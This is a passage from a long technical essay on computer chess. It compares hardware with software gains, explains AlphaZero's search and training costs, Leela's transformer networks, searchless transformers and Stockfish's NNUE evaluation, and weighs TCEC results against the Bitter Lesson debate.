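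Christiano proposed two matches to tell them apart. In the first, an old program plays on the hardware of its day, and the tester finds how little computation a new program needs to beat it. In the second, the new program plays on modern hardware, and the tester finds how much computation the old one needs to catch up. The first match measures the improvement with small amounts of computation, and the second also includes gains from adapting to larger amounts. He wanted to exclude opening books, endgame tables and learned rules that took more computation to produce than the old programmers could have used. He offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for a convincing test.

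Hippke's first study had already run much of the first match, a modern program on slow hardware, and his third attempted the second, an old program on fast hardware. Christiano later used further graphs from Hippke to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the world computer champion of 1995. He estimated that the newer software would have let a team win that championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000. At the 2015 level of play, software mattered more than hardware, because no realistic amount of computation would bring Fritz up to that level.

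The flattening curve would produce the difference between the two levels even without adaptation. In matches from unbalanced openings, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 165 points in ten-second games and by 164 in one-minute games, so it had improved by almost the same amount at both time limits. Stockfish 14 needed six times the thinking time to catch up in the ten-second games and 16 times in the one-minute games. Six times is about 2.6 doublings, worth 64 points each, and 16 times is four doublings, worth 41 each. The factor grew because each doubling adds fewer points at the longer limit.

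Rating gains give little sign that newer versions of Stockfish need large budgets. *Useful data* compares versions 7 to 10 at the same two time limits. Version 8 gained 96 points over version 7 in the shorter games and 100 in the longer ones, version 9 gained 58 and 69, and version 10 gained 71 and 66. According to the Computer Chess Index (2026), a set of ratings that one tester measured on a single processor, Stockfish improved between versions 8 and 15.1 by 456 points in games of eight seconds a side, 317 in one-minute games and 302 in games of nearly two and a half minutes. Draws hold down the figures for the longer games, so the improvement on the small budget was probably not much greater, though it was certainly not smaller.

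All these budgets are large by historical standards. In eight seconds, a modern processor can search millions of positions, more than Stockfish 8 could search in an hour on a 386 at 1,000 positions a second. The only evidence for smaller budgets is Hippke's extrapolation and Petersen's 59 games, and in both cases the slowed program was one that its developers had tuned for fast computers. Christiano had asked for whatever modern program works best on a very small machine, ideally from a team still working on the problem. Neither test used such a program, so both probably understate what better software could do on a very small budget.

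## AlphaZero, Leela and a network that plays without search: paying for compute before the game

Hippke's figures left out the computation done before the game, which is by far the larger part for AlphaZero, a program that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced in December 2017. AlphaZero began with the rules of chess and random moves, and could beat Stockfish after playing against itself for nine hours on about 5,000 specialised processors.

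### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a policy and a value. The policy is a probability for each legal move. The value is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result of the game for the side to move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a Monte Carlo tree search that uses both.

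The search runs many simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates the running average of every move on the path with this value, reversing the sign at each ply because a good result for one player is bad for the other.

At every position on the way down, the program has to pick which move to follow. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, who built a small program of the same type, gives the rule. It takes the move with the highest value of

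Q + 1.5 × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability from the policy, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position and n is the number that took this move. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has seldom tried. Suppose that 100 simulations have passed through a position with three legal moves.

| Move | P | n | Q | Bonus | Total |
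|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | +0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | +0.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | +0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The next simulation follows C, the move with the lowest probability, because its few visits went well. Suppose that simulation ends in a lost position, with a value of −1. C's average then falls to −0.04 and its total to 0.17, so the following simulation goes to A. A low probability delays a move without ruling it out, so the search can still find a sacrifice that the network undervalued.

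When the simulations are finished, the program plays the move with the most visits. The search averages the network's evaluations instead of applying minimax. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network, whose estimates are sometimes badly wrong, because many errors cancel out in an average, whereas minimax passes the largest error up to the top of the tree.

In training, AlphaZero played both sides and ran 800 simulations for each move. It picked moves at random in proportion to their visits, so that the games varied. Each position then supplied two targets for the network, the share of visits that each move had received (π) and the final result of the game (z, which is +1, 0 or −1). The training program adjusted the network's parameters θ to make this sum smaller:

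(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how far the value v was from the game's result. The second is large when the policy p gave a low probability to moves that the search visited often. The third, scaled by a small constant c, penalizes large parameters.

The second term trains the network to produce in one evaluation the answer that 800 simulations had reached. The next search starts from that better guess, so the same 800 simulations get further and give the network a better answer to learn. This is known as amortisation, since the program runs a search once, in training, and uses the result in every later game.

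### The two bills

A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues published DeepMind's full account, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018). They used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, to generate the training games and 16 newer ones to train the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and had played 44 million games by the end of the nine-hour run.

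The 5,000 chips ran for a combined 162 million seconds. At 40 milliseconds per move, the figure in the 2017 paper, that was enough time for about 4 billion moves, or a plausible 92 per game. At 800 simulations per move, training took roughly 3.2 trillion simulations.

AlphaZero used four TPUs and 44 ordinary processor cores in a match. Its training took nine hours but would have taken 15 months on those four TPUs.

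AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish, on 44 cores, about 60 million, but AlphaZero did far more arithmetic per position. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlphaZero's network had 27.6 million parameters. The network is convolutional, meaning that it applies the same small pattern detectors at every square, so it uses most parameters 64 times per position and needs about 1.8 billion operations. At 60,000 positions a second, that is over 100 trillion operations a second. Stockfish's 60 million positions need only about 240 billion clock cycles, even at the 4,000 cycles per position that Stockfish 8 took on a Pentium III. By this rough count, AlphaZero did over 400 times as much arithmetic as Stockfish, though TPU operations are simpler and cheaper than those of an ordinary processor.

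### The matches and the argument about hardware

In its first match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and drew the rest. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to the conditions in a statement that Pineta posted on the Lichess forum as *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. He said that the fixed minute per move made Stockfish's time management useless. He also said that this version of Stockfish was a year old, ran on far more threads than anyone had properly tested, and had too little memory for its transposition table. Romstad called the match "a comparison of apples to orangutans", according to *Reactions about AlphaZero from top GMs*, a thread on TalkChess.

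*Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* reports that grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest", mainly because Stockfish had no opening book. He thought processing power was a secondary issue and that AlphaZero would have won anyway, though by a smaller margin.

DeepMind's 2018 matches addressed most of these objections. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish ran on 44 cores, as in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the leading tournament for chess programs. In the main match, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, a lead of 52 Elo points, compared with 100 in the first match. Nakamura was right about the margin, although longer games also produce more draws. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book.

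The hardware was still unequal. AlphaZero had as many CPU cores as Stockfish, plus four TPUs, each of which ran a network about as fast as a Titan V, a high-end graphics card. Stockfish 8 could not run on TPUs, and AlphaZero would have run very slowly on CPU cores alone.

The games at unequal thinking time are better evidence than any conversion between chips. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the time, searching a ten-thousandth as many positions. Cutting its computation by a factor of ten therefore lowered its rating by less than its 52-point Elo lead, or under 16 points per halving. AlphaZero had far more computation than it needed at these time limits, so the match hardly tested how it plays when computation is scarce. By my rough count of operations, it did some 40 times as much arithmetic as Stockfish even with a tenth of the time.

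### Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that uses the same method, and volunteers supply the computers that play its training games. Its early networks were convolutional, but newer ones are transformers, the type of network behind large language models. In a transformer, every part of the input can draw directly on every other part, which suits a game in which a bishop in one corner can attack the opposite corner.

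*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design. Each of the 64 squares is a separate input, and the network also computes from the position how much attention each square should pay to each other square. The design does not specify how a rook moves, but it gives the network a place to store such relations. In small test networks, this feature added 83 rating points over a plain transformer, and a network with it needed only about 60% of the computation to match one without it.

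Monroe and colleagues put a 191-million-parameter transformer into Leela and played it against Leela with a convolutional network of about the same size. The transformer version was 105 to 112 points stronger at each of three time limits, over 2,000 games per limit. Versions of Leela with transformers have beaten Stockfish to win one TCEC knockout cup and two TCEC Swiss tournaments.

Stockfish is still ahead of Leela on the rating lists. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Computer Chess Rating Lists ratings for 19 April 2026 of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. At that gap, Leela would score about 23% against Stockfish, which by then had a small neural network of its own. Short tournaments are noisy, and the order also depends on the hardware, because Leela needs graphics processors and loses more strength on slow ordinary processors than Stockfish 8 did.

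Monroe and colleagues say that generating games takes by far the most compute in AlphaZero's method, because every position requires hundreds of network evaluations. They trained the new network on existing games instead, which an earlier Leela network had played in 2024 at 600 positions a move. The new network became stronger than the earlier one. It made almost no difference whether a convolutional network or a transformer had produced the games, so one set of games can train several generations of networks.

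### Training on eight graphics processors

Braun's program shows how much less compute it now takes to train a chess program from scratch. Starting from random play, it trained for two and a half days on a single machine with eight GPUs, or 480 GPU-hours, compared with AlphaZero's 45,000 TPU-hours. It played 3.25 million games and ran about 100 billion simulations, roughly 1/32 as many as AlphaZero. The final network has 6.32 million parameters.

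Most of the savings came from general engineering. Braun started with a smaller, faster network and replaced it when its progress slowed, raised the number of simulations per move from 300 to 800 as play improved, and did most of the arithmetic in eight-bit integers. Several clever ideas failed. Giving harder positions more search made the learning worse by about 60 to 100 points. Reusing results for positions reached by different move orders, as a transposition table does, avoided fewer than 0.2% of evaluations and slowed the search by 8%.

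Braun then ran 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, which could search only a fixed number of positions per move. The table gives the closest match at each budget.

| Braun's simulations per move | Stockfish 13's positions per move | Braun's score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,000 | 44% | 1,658 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 48% | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 45% | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 52% | 3,114 |
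| 100,000 | 200,000 | 53% | 3,251 |

Each simulation was worth about 100 Stockfish positions when the network ran 100 simulations, but only about two when it ran 100,000. The learned network's advantage per position is therefore greatest when it can examine very few. The 2017 AlphaZero paper found the opposite, that AlphaZero gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time, but it used an older version of Stockfish with the small transposition table that Romstad complained about.

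Stockfish is much faster. Braun estimates that 100,000 simulations take nearly five seconds, and Stockfish can search 200,000 positions in less than one second on an ordinary processor.

These figures also allow a rough test of Nielsen's guess that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. Deep Blue's general-purpose processors ran at a combined 3.6 billion cycles a second. At one operation per cycle, they would have needed about 50,000 years to run AlphaZero's 3.2 trillion training simulations, and about 350 years to run Braun's more efficient training.

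Playing would have taken far less computation than training. Braun's network needs about 400 million operations per position, so the same processors could have evaluated about nine positions a second, or 1,600 in three minutes. According to the table, that is enough for a rating above 2,900. However, the rating scale comes from games between programs, and the estimate assumes one useful operation per cycle, which real processors would not have reached. Training made the method impractical in 1997, but a network that had already been trained might have been competitive with Deep Blue.

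### A transformer that learned from Stockfish

Ruoss and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, asked how much of a search program's skill a network could learn if it did no searching itself. They took 10 million human games from Lichess, containing about 530 million different positions. For every legal move in every position, they had Stockfish 16 search for 50 milliseconds and estimate the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion labelled moves.

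A formula converts Stockfish's score into a winning percentage, which makes a one-pawn advantage about 59%. The researchers divided the 0–100% range into 128 equal bins and trained a transformer to predict the bin from the position and the move, both written as text. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and chooses the move with the highest expected percentage. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) classes this as a search of depth one, so "without search" means that the program doesn't evaluate the opponent's replies.

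The labels took 8,864 days of processor time, or about 24 years, spread over many machines. Training each large network then used 128 fifth-generation TPUs. In a smaller experiment, giving Stockfish ten times as long to label each move did not improve the network's results on chess puzzles.

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, where it played 174 games. Its rating against other programs there was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap: people resign lost games, while programs play on; the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings drift apart; and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. They also ran a tournament between programs, with 400 games for each pair.

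| Program | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% | 4.5 ms |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% | 293 ms |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% | 4.3 ms |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% | 116 ms |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% | 57 ms |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | 2711 | 99.8% | 1,525 ms |
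| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100% | 1,501 ms |

The transformer was about 410 Elo points weaker than its teacher. Larger networks were stronger, but the gains shrank. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and roughly doubling that to 270 million added 40. The researchers could not tell whether more scale would close the gap. Searching with 400 simulations added 566 points to Leela's network and 693 to AlphaZero's, so search still made even a very good network much stronger.

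The network also had two weaknesses because it looked at only one position at a time. It could not detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which is a draw, so the researchers added a check. In overwhelmingly won positions, many moves fell into the top bin, and the program moved back and forth among them without finishing the game. To prevent this, it played Stockfish's choice when its own five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed. Stockfish therefore helped to convert some of the wins behind the rating of 2895.

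### Later networks that play without search

Later networks needed much less computation. Monroe and colleagues entered their 191-million-parameter Leela network in a similar tournament, where it played its policy's top choice on each move. Its rating was 2374, against 2299 for the 270-million-parameter transformer. It used 7.6 billion operations per move, compared with 427 billion for the older network. This 56-fold reduction comes partly from evaluating one position per move instead of about 20. The rest comes from a design that suits the board and perhaps from better training games.

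*Stop Regressing* (2024) improved results by changing the training method to give partial credit for predicting a bin close to the right one. With this change, a 270-million-parameter network matched the puzzle score that AlphaZero reached using 400 simulations. Ruoss and colleagues adopted the method. The network in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* predicts a likely sequence of future moves before choosing its move, and was rated 653 points above a transformer trained only to predict the best move.

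A network may also look ahead within a single evaluation. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found signs that a Leela network represents its own best future moves. But Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point to research in which such networks find the winning move in their middle layers but then replace it with a safer one in the last.

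Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct this by letting Leela's network play itself without search and learn from the results. Puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. When they trained a copy on puzzles alone, it solved even more but lost about 260 rating points. Puzzle scores are therefore weak evidence of playing strength, which also explains why the transformer nearly matched AlphaZero on puzzles while trailing it by 171 points in games.

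They also think the evidence doesn't justify "grandmaster", the usual label for these networks. The label is based on online blitz or games between programs. The only other record they found of a network playing a person is a five-game exhibition, reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), in which a Leela network beat a player rated about 2100 by 5–0. Nobody has tested one of these networks at the slow time limits in which grandmasters earn their titles.

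### When paying in advance is worth it

If training costs T and each game costs r to play, the average cost over G games is

T / G + r.

AlphaZero's training took about 45,000 TPU-hours. A long match game took about 13, since it ran for a little over three hours on four TPUs. If AlphaZero had been trained to play only one such game, almost all the compute would have gone to training. After about 3,400 games, playing would have used as much compute as training, and after a million, training would have been a tiny share of the total.

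The calculation is less favourable for Ruoss and colleagues' transformer. Labelling the data took as much Stockfish time as choosing a move in 530 million positions. Even if the network needed no compute to run, it would have to play that many moves, or about 13 million games, to make up for that time. It would also play worse than Stockfish, so the fair comparison is with Stockfish given much less thinking time. The researchers did not intend to build a competitive program, and they say that theirs is too slow for tournaments with limited computation.

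A large network that plays without search can use about as much computation per move as a good search program on a 1994 desktop computer. The Leela network's single evaluation takes 7.6 billion operations. Hippke estimates that Stockfish 8, which does search, needed about 12 billion instructions per move to reach Kasparov's level on a 486. The two programs' ratings are on different scales, so they can't be used to determine which program is stronger.

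Whether compute is expensive depends on who is paying for it and when. A person who downloads Leela gets a trained network for free and needs only a graphics card to run it. A laboratory that wants a new network for a new game must first pay for the training games. A programmer with a pocket computer may be unable to run the finished network at all, even if it is free.

### What the programs took from people

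According to DeepMind, AlphaZero received the rules of chess and a grid-shaped encoding of the board and moves that included castling rights and repeated positions. It used the typical number of legal moves to set the amount of random exploration, and it declared very long games drawn. It had no piece values, opening book or endgame tables. When the researchers replaced the grid of moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower and the result was almost identical. The same program also learned shogi and Go.

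| Program | From people | From another program |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Rules, encoding, typical number of moves, limit on game length | Nothing |
| Leela's 191-million-parameter transformer | Rules, encoding, a design that suits the geometry of the board | Self-play games by an earlier Leela network |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | Legal moves, encoding, 10 million human games, two fixes for its weaknesses | 15.3 billion labels from Stockfish 16 |

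AlphaZero is a clear example of Sutton's Bitter Lesson. Leela's transformer is more specialised because its designers considered how chess pieces relate to squares, which reduced the computation it needed.

The transformer that learned from Stockfish has no handwritten rules about pawns or kings, yet it depends on human chess knowledge more than the other systems here. Stockfish 16 evaluated positions with a network that had learned from an earlier Stockfish, whose evaluation used rules written by people. Some of those programmers' knowledge reached the transformer through these two rounds of training. In a new game without a strong program to copy, someone would first have to write one or pay for self-play.

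## Stockfish's small neural network: a learned evaluation built for a tight budget

Stockfish 16, whose evaluations Ruoss and colleagues used to train their transformer, scores positions with its own neural network. The network runs on an ordinary processor and is fast enough for a program that searches tens of millions of positions a second. Programmers call the design NNUE, the initials of "efficiently updatable neural network" in reverse order.

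### A design from Japanese chess

The design comes from shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Yu Nasu's *EUNN* (2018) describes it as part of an entry for that year's world computer shogi championship. Nearly all the strongest shogi programs then used a linear evaluation, which added up learned weights for each arrangement of three pieces on the board. This was very fast because a program could adjust the old total after a move instead of computing a new one. But a plain sum cannot express that an arrangement is useful in one situation and worthless in another.

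A neural network can express this. The shogi programs that had tried one mostly used large convolutional networks, which had to evaluate positions in batches on graphics processors to run fast enough. Alpha-beta search works badly with batches, because it uses each score to decide which positions it can skip next. Nasu therefore designed a network that evaluates one position at a time on an ordinary processor. He chose its size so that the program would search about as many positions per second as it had with the linear function.

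According to YaneuraOu's *Stockfish NNUE* (2020), a guide from the makers of a leading shogi program, shogi programmers had borrowed ideas from Stockfish's search for about five years and given almost nothing back. In 2019 the shogi programmer Hisayori Noda put Nasu's kind of network into Stockfish, partly to return the favour. YaneuraOu's author, Motohiro Isozaki, had predicted a gain of about 100 rating points. In June 2020 the new version was weaker than the original, but volunteers trained better networks, and by August it was clearly stronger.

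### The work for one move

The network's input is a list of yes-or-no facts. Each fact combines the square of a player's own king with the kind and square of one piece other than a king, such as "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3". With 64 king squares, ten kinds of piece (five for each side) and 64 squares for that piece, there are 40,960 facts. Another 64 unused inputs, left over from shogi, bring the total to 41,024, according to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021). The program uses one list from White's point of view and one from Black's. At most 30 facts in each list are true, because the board never holds more than 30 pieces besides the kings.

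The first layer of the network has 256 weights for every fact. For each list, the program adds the weights of the true facts to a fixed set of 256 starting values, which gives 256 totals. If a player moves a knight from f3 to e5, only two facts in each list change, so the program can compute the new totals from the old ones:

new totals = old totals − weights for the knight on f3 + weights for the knight on e5

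A capture changes a third fact in each list, because a piece disappears. A king move changes every fact in that king's own list, so the program has to add that list up again. When the search takes a move back, the program undoes the adjustment.

The 512 totals then pass through two layers with 32 outputs each, and a final step that produces a single score. These steps take 512 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 = 17,440 multiplications, which the program must redo in full for every position it evaluates. The table compares ways of computing the first layer.

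| Method for the first layer | Additions in the first layer | Multiplications in later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Go through every fact, true or false | 21 million | 17,440 |
| Add up only the true facts | up to 15,360 | 17,440 |
| Adjust the stored totals after a capture | 1,536 | 17,440 |
| Adjust the stored totals after an ordinary move | 1,024 | 17,440 |

Skipping the false facts cuts the arithmetic from 21 million operations to about 33,000. Adjusting the stored totals, which is the "efficient updating" in the network's name, then cuts the remainder by a little under half, to about 18,500.

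The network also uses small numbers, with 16-bit integers in the first layer and 8-bit weights in the later ones. Many ordinary processors can work on 256 bits with one instruction, so they can add 16 of the larger numbers or multiply 32 of the smaller ones at once. An ordinary move then takes about 64 instructions for the first layer and 545 for the multiplications, plus some for moving data and summing the products.

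AlphaZero's network needed about 1.8 billion operations per position, about 100,000 times as many as Stockfish's first network. Stockfish's network still had 10.5 million weights, more than a third of AlphaZero's 27.6 million, but it needed far less computation because it used very few of them at a time. By cp4space's figures, Stockfish searched about 50 million positions a second with its network, and Leela searched 40,000. If Leela's network needed about as many operations per position as AlphaZero's, Leela did about 80 times as much arithmetic per second as Stockfish.

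The network was small for 2020 but would have been large for 1994. Its first layer takes up 21 megabytes, more memory than most desktop computers had then. Early processors also lacked instructions that handle many numbers at once. Stockfish 8 used about 12,000 clock cycles per position on a 75-megahertz Pentium. The network's 17,440 multiplications would have more than doubled that even at one per cycle, which was faster than the Pentium could manage. Some programmers still work under tighter limits. Chessdom's *Innovations in Top Chess Engine Championship Season 28* (2025) mentions chess programs with ratings above 3100 that are only 4,096 bytes, which leaves room for very few weights.

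### The gain in 2020 and the end of the hand-written evaluation

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two tests from August 2020, when the developers adopted the network. With ten seconds a side plus a tenth of a second per move, the version with the network won 24,193 games against the version with the hand-written evaluation, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, a gain of 93 Elo points. With twice as much time and eight processor threads instead of one, it gained 89 points over 40,000 games.

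The network achieved this although it halved the program's speed. In Laskos's measurements, a halving lowered playing strength by about 80 points at the largest budgets and by more at smaller ones. If that held for Stockfish in 2020, the network's more accurate evaluation was worth at least 170 points when both versions searched the same number of positions. Belle's designers had faced the same trade-off between chess knowledge and search speed. In Stockfish, the learned evaluation strengthened play by more than the loss of speed weakened it.

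For a while, Stockfish still used the hand-written function when one side was far ahead in material, because a rough score is good enough there and the function produced one faster than the network. Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* reports that this made the program up to 10% faster and added 20 rating points.

The developers removed the classical evaluation function in 2023. By then it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to the project's documentation as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. In their explanation, reproduced in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, the developers called the function probably the best of its class, but said it made up about a quarter of the program's code and had become unimportant to its strength. They measured losses of 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 points from removing it, in three tests of 100,000 games each. They also suggested that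 a faster and less accurate network might do the same job. Version 16.1, the first release without the old function, had a small second network, which the developers have now dropped too, according to Stockfish's 2026 announcement of version 19.

### Computation in training and testing

To train the first networks, Stockfish searched millions of positions to a moderate depth with its hand-written evaluation, and the networks learned to predict the score each search returned. A search of many plies gives a more accurate score than the evaluation function alone, so a network could surpass the function it had learned from. Developers then used the improved program to produce data for the next network, amortising search as AlphaZero's training does.

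Leela became an important source of data in 2021, when Stockfish's developers combined billions of positions that Leela had evaluated with billions that Stockfish had evaluated for version 14. They could train a good network on this data in a couple of hours with a graphics processor. According to cp4space, producing the data takes orders of magnitude more compute than the training.

By January 2026, when version 18 came out, Stockfish's training process could use over 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela. Version 19 used hundreds of billions, all rescored with a strong Leela network. The compute this took depends on how much Leela searched for each evaluation. If it examined 600 positions for each, as it did for the games that Monroe and colleagues used, 100 billion evaluations would have taken 60 trillion runs of its network. That is almost 20 times the number of simulations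 in AlphaZero's training. A single run per position would have taken a 600th as much compute.

Testing also uses a great deal of computation. Volunteers lend their computers to a system called Fishtest, which tests each change by playing the changed version of Stockfish against the current one. Most changes affect playing strength only slightly, so the tests have to be long. If half the games are drawn, a 100-game match measures the difference between two programs to within about 50 Elo points. The 100,000-game tests that measured the effect of removing the hand-written function were accurate to about one point.

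At around 60 moves per game, the two tests of the new network in 2020 would have taken a single core about 260 days. According to Stockfish's announcement of version 16, Fishtest can now run tests on tens of thousands of cores. Ten thousand cores would finish the same work in about 40 minutes. The hand-written evaluation that lost to the network had already benefited from the same kind of testing.

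### Matches against Leela

The two programs have met most often in the TCEC superfinal, a 100-game match between each season's two best programs. The scores below come from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* and Leela Chess Zero's own record of its hardware and results. Seasons 22 and 29 are missing because Leela did not reach the final.

| Season | Year the final ended | Stockfish's evaluation | Leela's graphics processors | Stockfish–Leela |
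|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2020 | Hand-written | 4 RTX 2080 Ti | 47.5–52.5 |
| 18 | 2020 | Hand-written | 4 V100 | 53.5–46.5 |
| 19 | 2020 | Network | 4 V100 | 54.5–45.5 |
| 20 | 2021 | Network | 4 V100 | 53–47 |
| 21 | 2021 | Network | 4 V100 | 56–44 |
| 23 | 2022 | Network | 2 A100 | 58.5–41.5 |
| 24 | 2023 | Network | 2 A100 | 52–48 |
| 25 | 2023 | Network | 2 A100 | 52–48 |
| 26 | 2024 | Network | 2 A100 | 57–43 |
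| 27 | 2025 | Network | 2 A100 | 58.5–41.5 |
| 28 | 2025 | Network | 8 RTX 5090 | 57.5–42.5 |

Stockfish and Leela were about level before Stockfish adopted its network. Uski's *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), a forum thread, lists two earlier finals, in which Leela scored 49.5 and 53.5 points. These bring Leela's total over the four finals against the hand-written evaluation to 202 points out of 400. Leela also won the final of another tournament in spring 2020, according to *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship* (2020).

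Stockfish has won all nine of its finals against Leela since adopting the network. Leela scored 401 of the 900 points in them (44.6%), which puts Stockfish about 38 Elo points ahead. Chance cannot explain that lead over so many games, but it is much smaller than the 93 points the network added in Stockfish's games against itself. Leela was improving over the same years, and games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences in strength.

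The championship gives each program the kind of hardware it was designed for. In season 28, Stockfish could use 512 threads on two AMD processors with 256 cores between them, and Leela had eight of Nvidia's fastest consumer graphics cards. Ed Schröder, who wrote the Rebel programs, asked in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (2026) whether this was fair, and another forum member replied that Leela's cards had 174,080 cores. Comparing the core counts is of little use because a graphics core does much less than a processor core.

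Electricity use is a better common measure. By Chessdom's count, Leela's eight graphics cards draw about 3,600 watts. AMD rates Stockfish's two processors at 360 watts each, or 720 in all, so Stockfish won with about a fifth of the power. In a Hacker News thread, *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, one commenter suggested giving each program an energy budget instead of a time limit. Leela would probably have done worse in a final played that way.

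Both sides received much faster machines between seasons 27 and 28. Stockfish's processors became about five times as fast by Chessdom's estimate, and Leela's new graphics cards drew seven times as much power as its old ones. Leela's score rose from 41.5 to 42.5, and would have been half a point higher if it had not run out of time in a drawn position, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). A single 100-game match could hide a change of several points, but these results give no sign that the program with the larger network gains more from a larger budget.

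In season 29, which ended in April 2026, Stockfish beat Reckless, a newer program, by 59 to 41. Leela missed the final, although according to Uski it scored 50% against Stockfish in the division that decided the finalists.

### Breunig's argument

Drew Breunig's *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) treats these results as a counterexample to Sutton. He argues that Leela is the true example of the bitter lesson, because it started with only the rules and learned by playing an enormous number of games. The Stockfish team put a small purpose-built network inside a conventional chess program and beat Leela. Stockfish searched more efficiently, looked more moves ahead and made better use of the hardware, and it can run on an iPhone. He concludes that computation is a constraint, and that people building AI products should not be afraid of hand-written logic or specialised models.

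He is wrong to write that the Stockfish team "heisted Leela's deep learning techniques". The network came from shogi, where Nasu had developed it by extending the linear evaluations already in use. Nasu knew of AlphaZero and deliberately chose a very different structure. The first chess networks learned from Stockfish's own searches. Leela's data came in a year later and contributed a lot to later versions of Stockfish, but the design did not come from Leela.

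Breunig also says that Stockfish crushed Leela "overnight" and has been unbeaten since. Stockfish had already won the last final before it adopted the network, and it won the next by only nine points. It has won every season final since then, but it has lost other events. Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7* reports that Leela finished a point ahead of Stockfish 17 in a tournament with many programs.

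A larger problem is his claim that the Stockfish team rejected scaling and "went backward" to a smaller model. Stockfish's network is smaller than Leela's, but Stockfish had no network before 2020. The team doubled the computation spent on each position and enlarged the network for version 14. These changes moved Stockfish towards more learning and more computation per position, the direction Sutton would have recommended.

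Breunig's practical point is better supported. Stockfish's developers say version 18 is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. Stockfish is a better choice than Leela for someone with a phone and no graphics card, and a programmer who had followed the lesson by building the largest possible network would not have produced a program for that person.

### The reply on Sutton's behalf

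Sutton's defenders can cite the handwritten evaluation function that the network replaced. For decades, from Cray Blitz to Deep Blue with its 8,000 patterns, programmers put most of their chess knowledge into the evaluation function. Strong programmers had spent years on Stockfish's version and tested it over millions of games. A few volunteers trained the first networks within weeks, and those networks beat the handwritten version by about 90 points at half the speed. Three years later, removing the handwritten version lowered Stockfish's rating by about two points.

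Defenders of the Bitter Lesson can point out that Stockfish's network needs little compute to run because others have already supplied the compute for hundreds of billions of training positions and for the games on Fishtest. Stockfish now depends on both search and learning, the two methods that Sutton recommends. Version 18 can also use very large machines, searching over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware.

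The two sides mostly disagree about what the word "general" describes. Breunig applies it to the finished program, and a chess program with a small chess network is not general. Sutton's essay is about methods, and learning an evaluation from search results is a general method that Stockfish's developers took from another game. Leela is not general by Breunig's standard either. Its method could learn other games, but the network in these finals can only play chess, and its designers fitted it to the geometry of the board. The finals therefore compare two specialised programs. Leela uses most of its computation to judge each position, while Stockfish uses most of its computation to reach many more positions.

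### Knowledge and specialisation

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, distinguish domain knowledge from domain specialisation. Domain knowledge is the facts and rules that people put into a system by hand, while domain specialisation is building or training a system for one task only. They accept the bitter lesson as a claim about domain knowledge, which they expect to matter less as computation grows, but argue that specialisation will remain useful. In their example of protein folding, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build the system, but it will still do better if it works only on proteins.

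The table applies the distinction to the parts of Stockfish.

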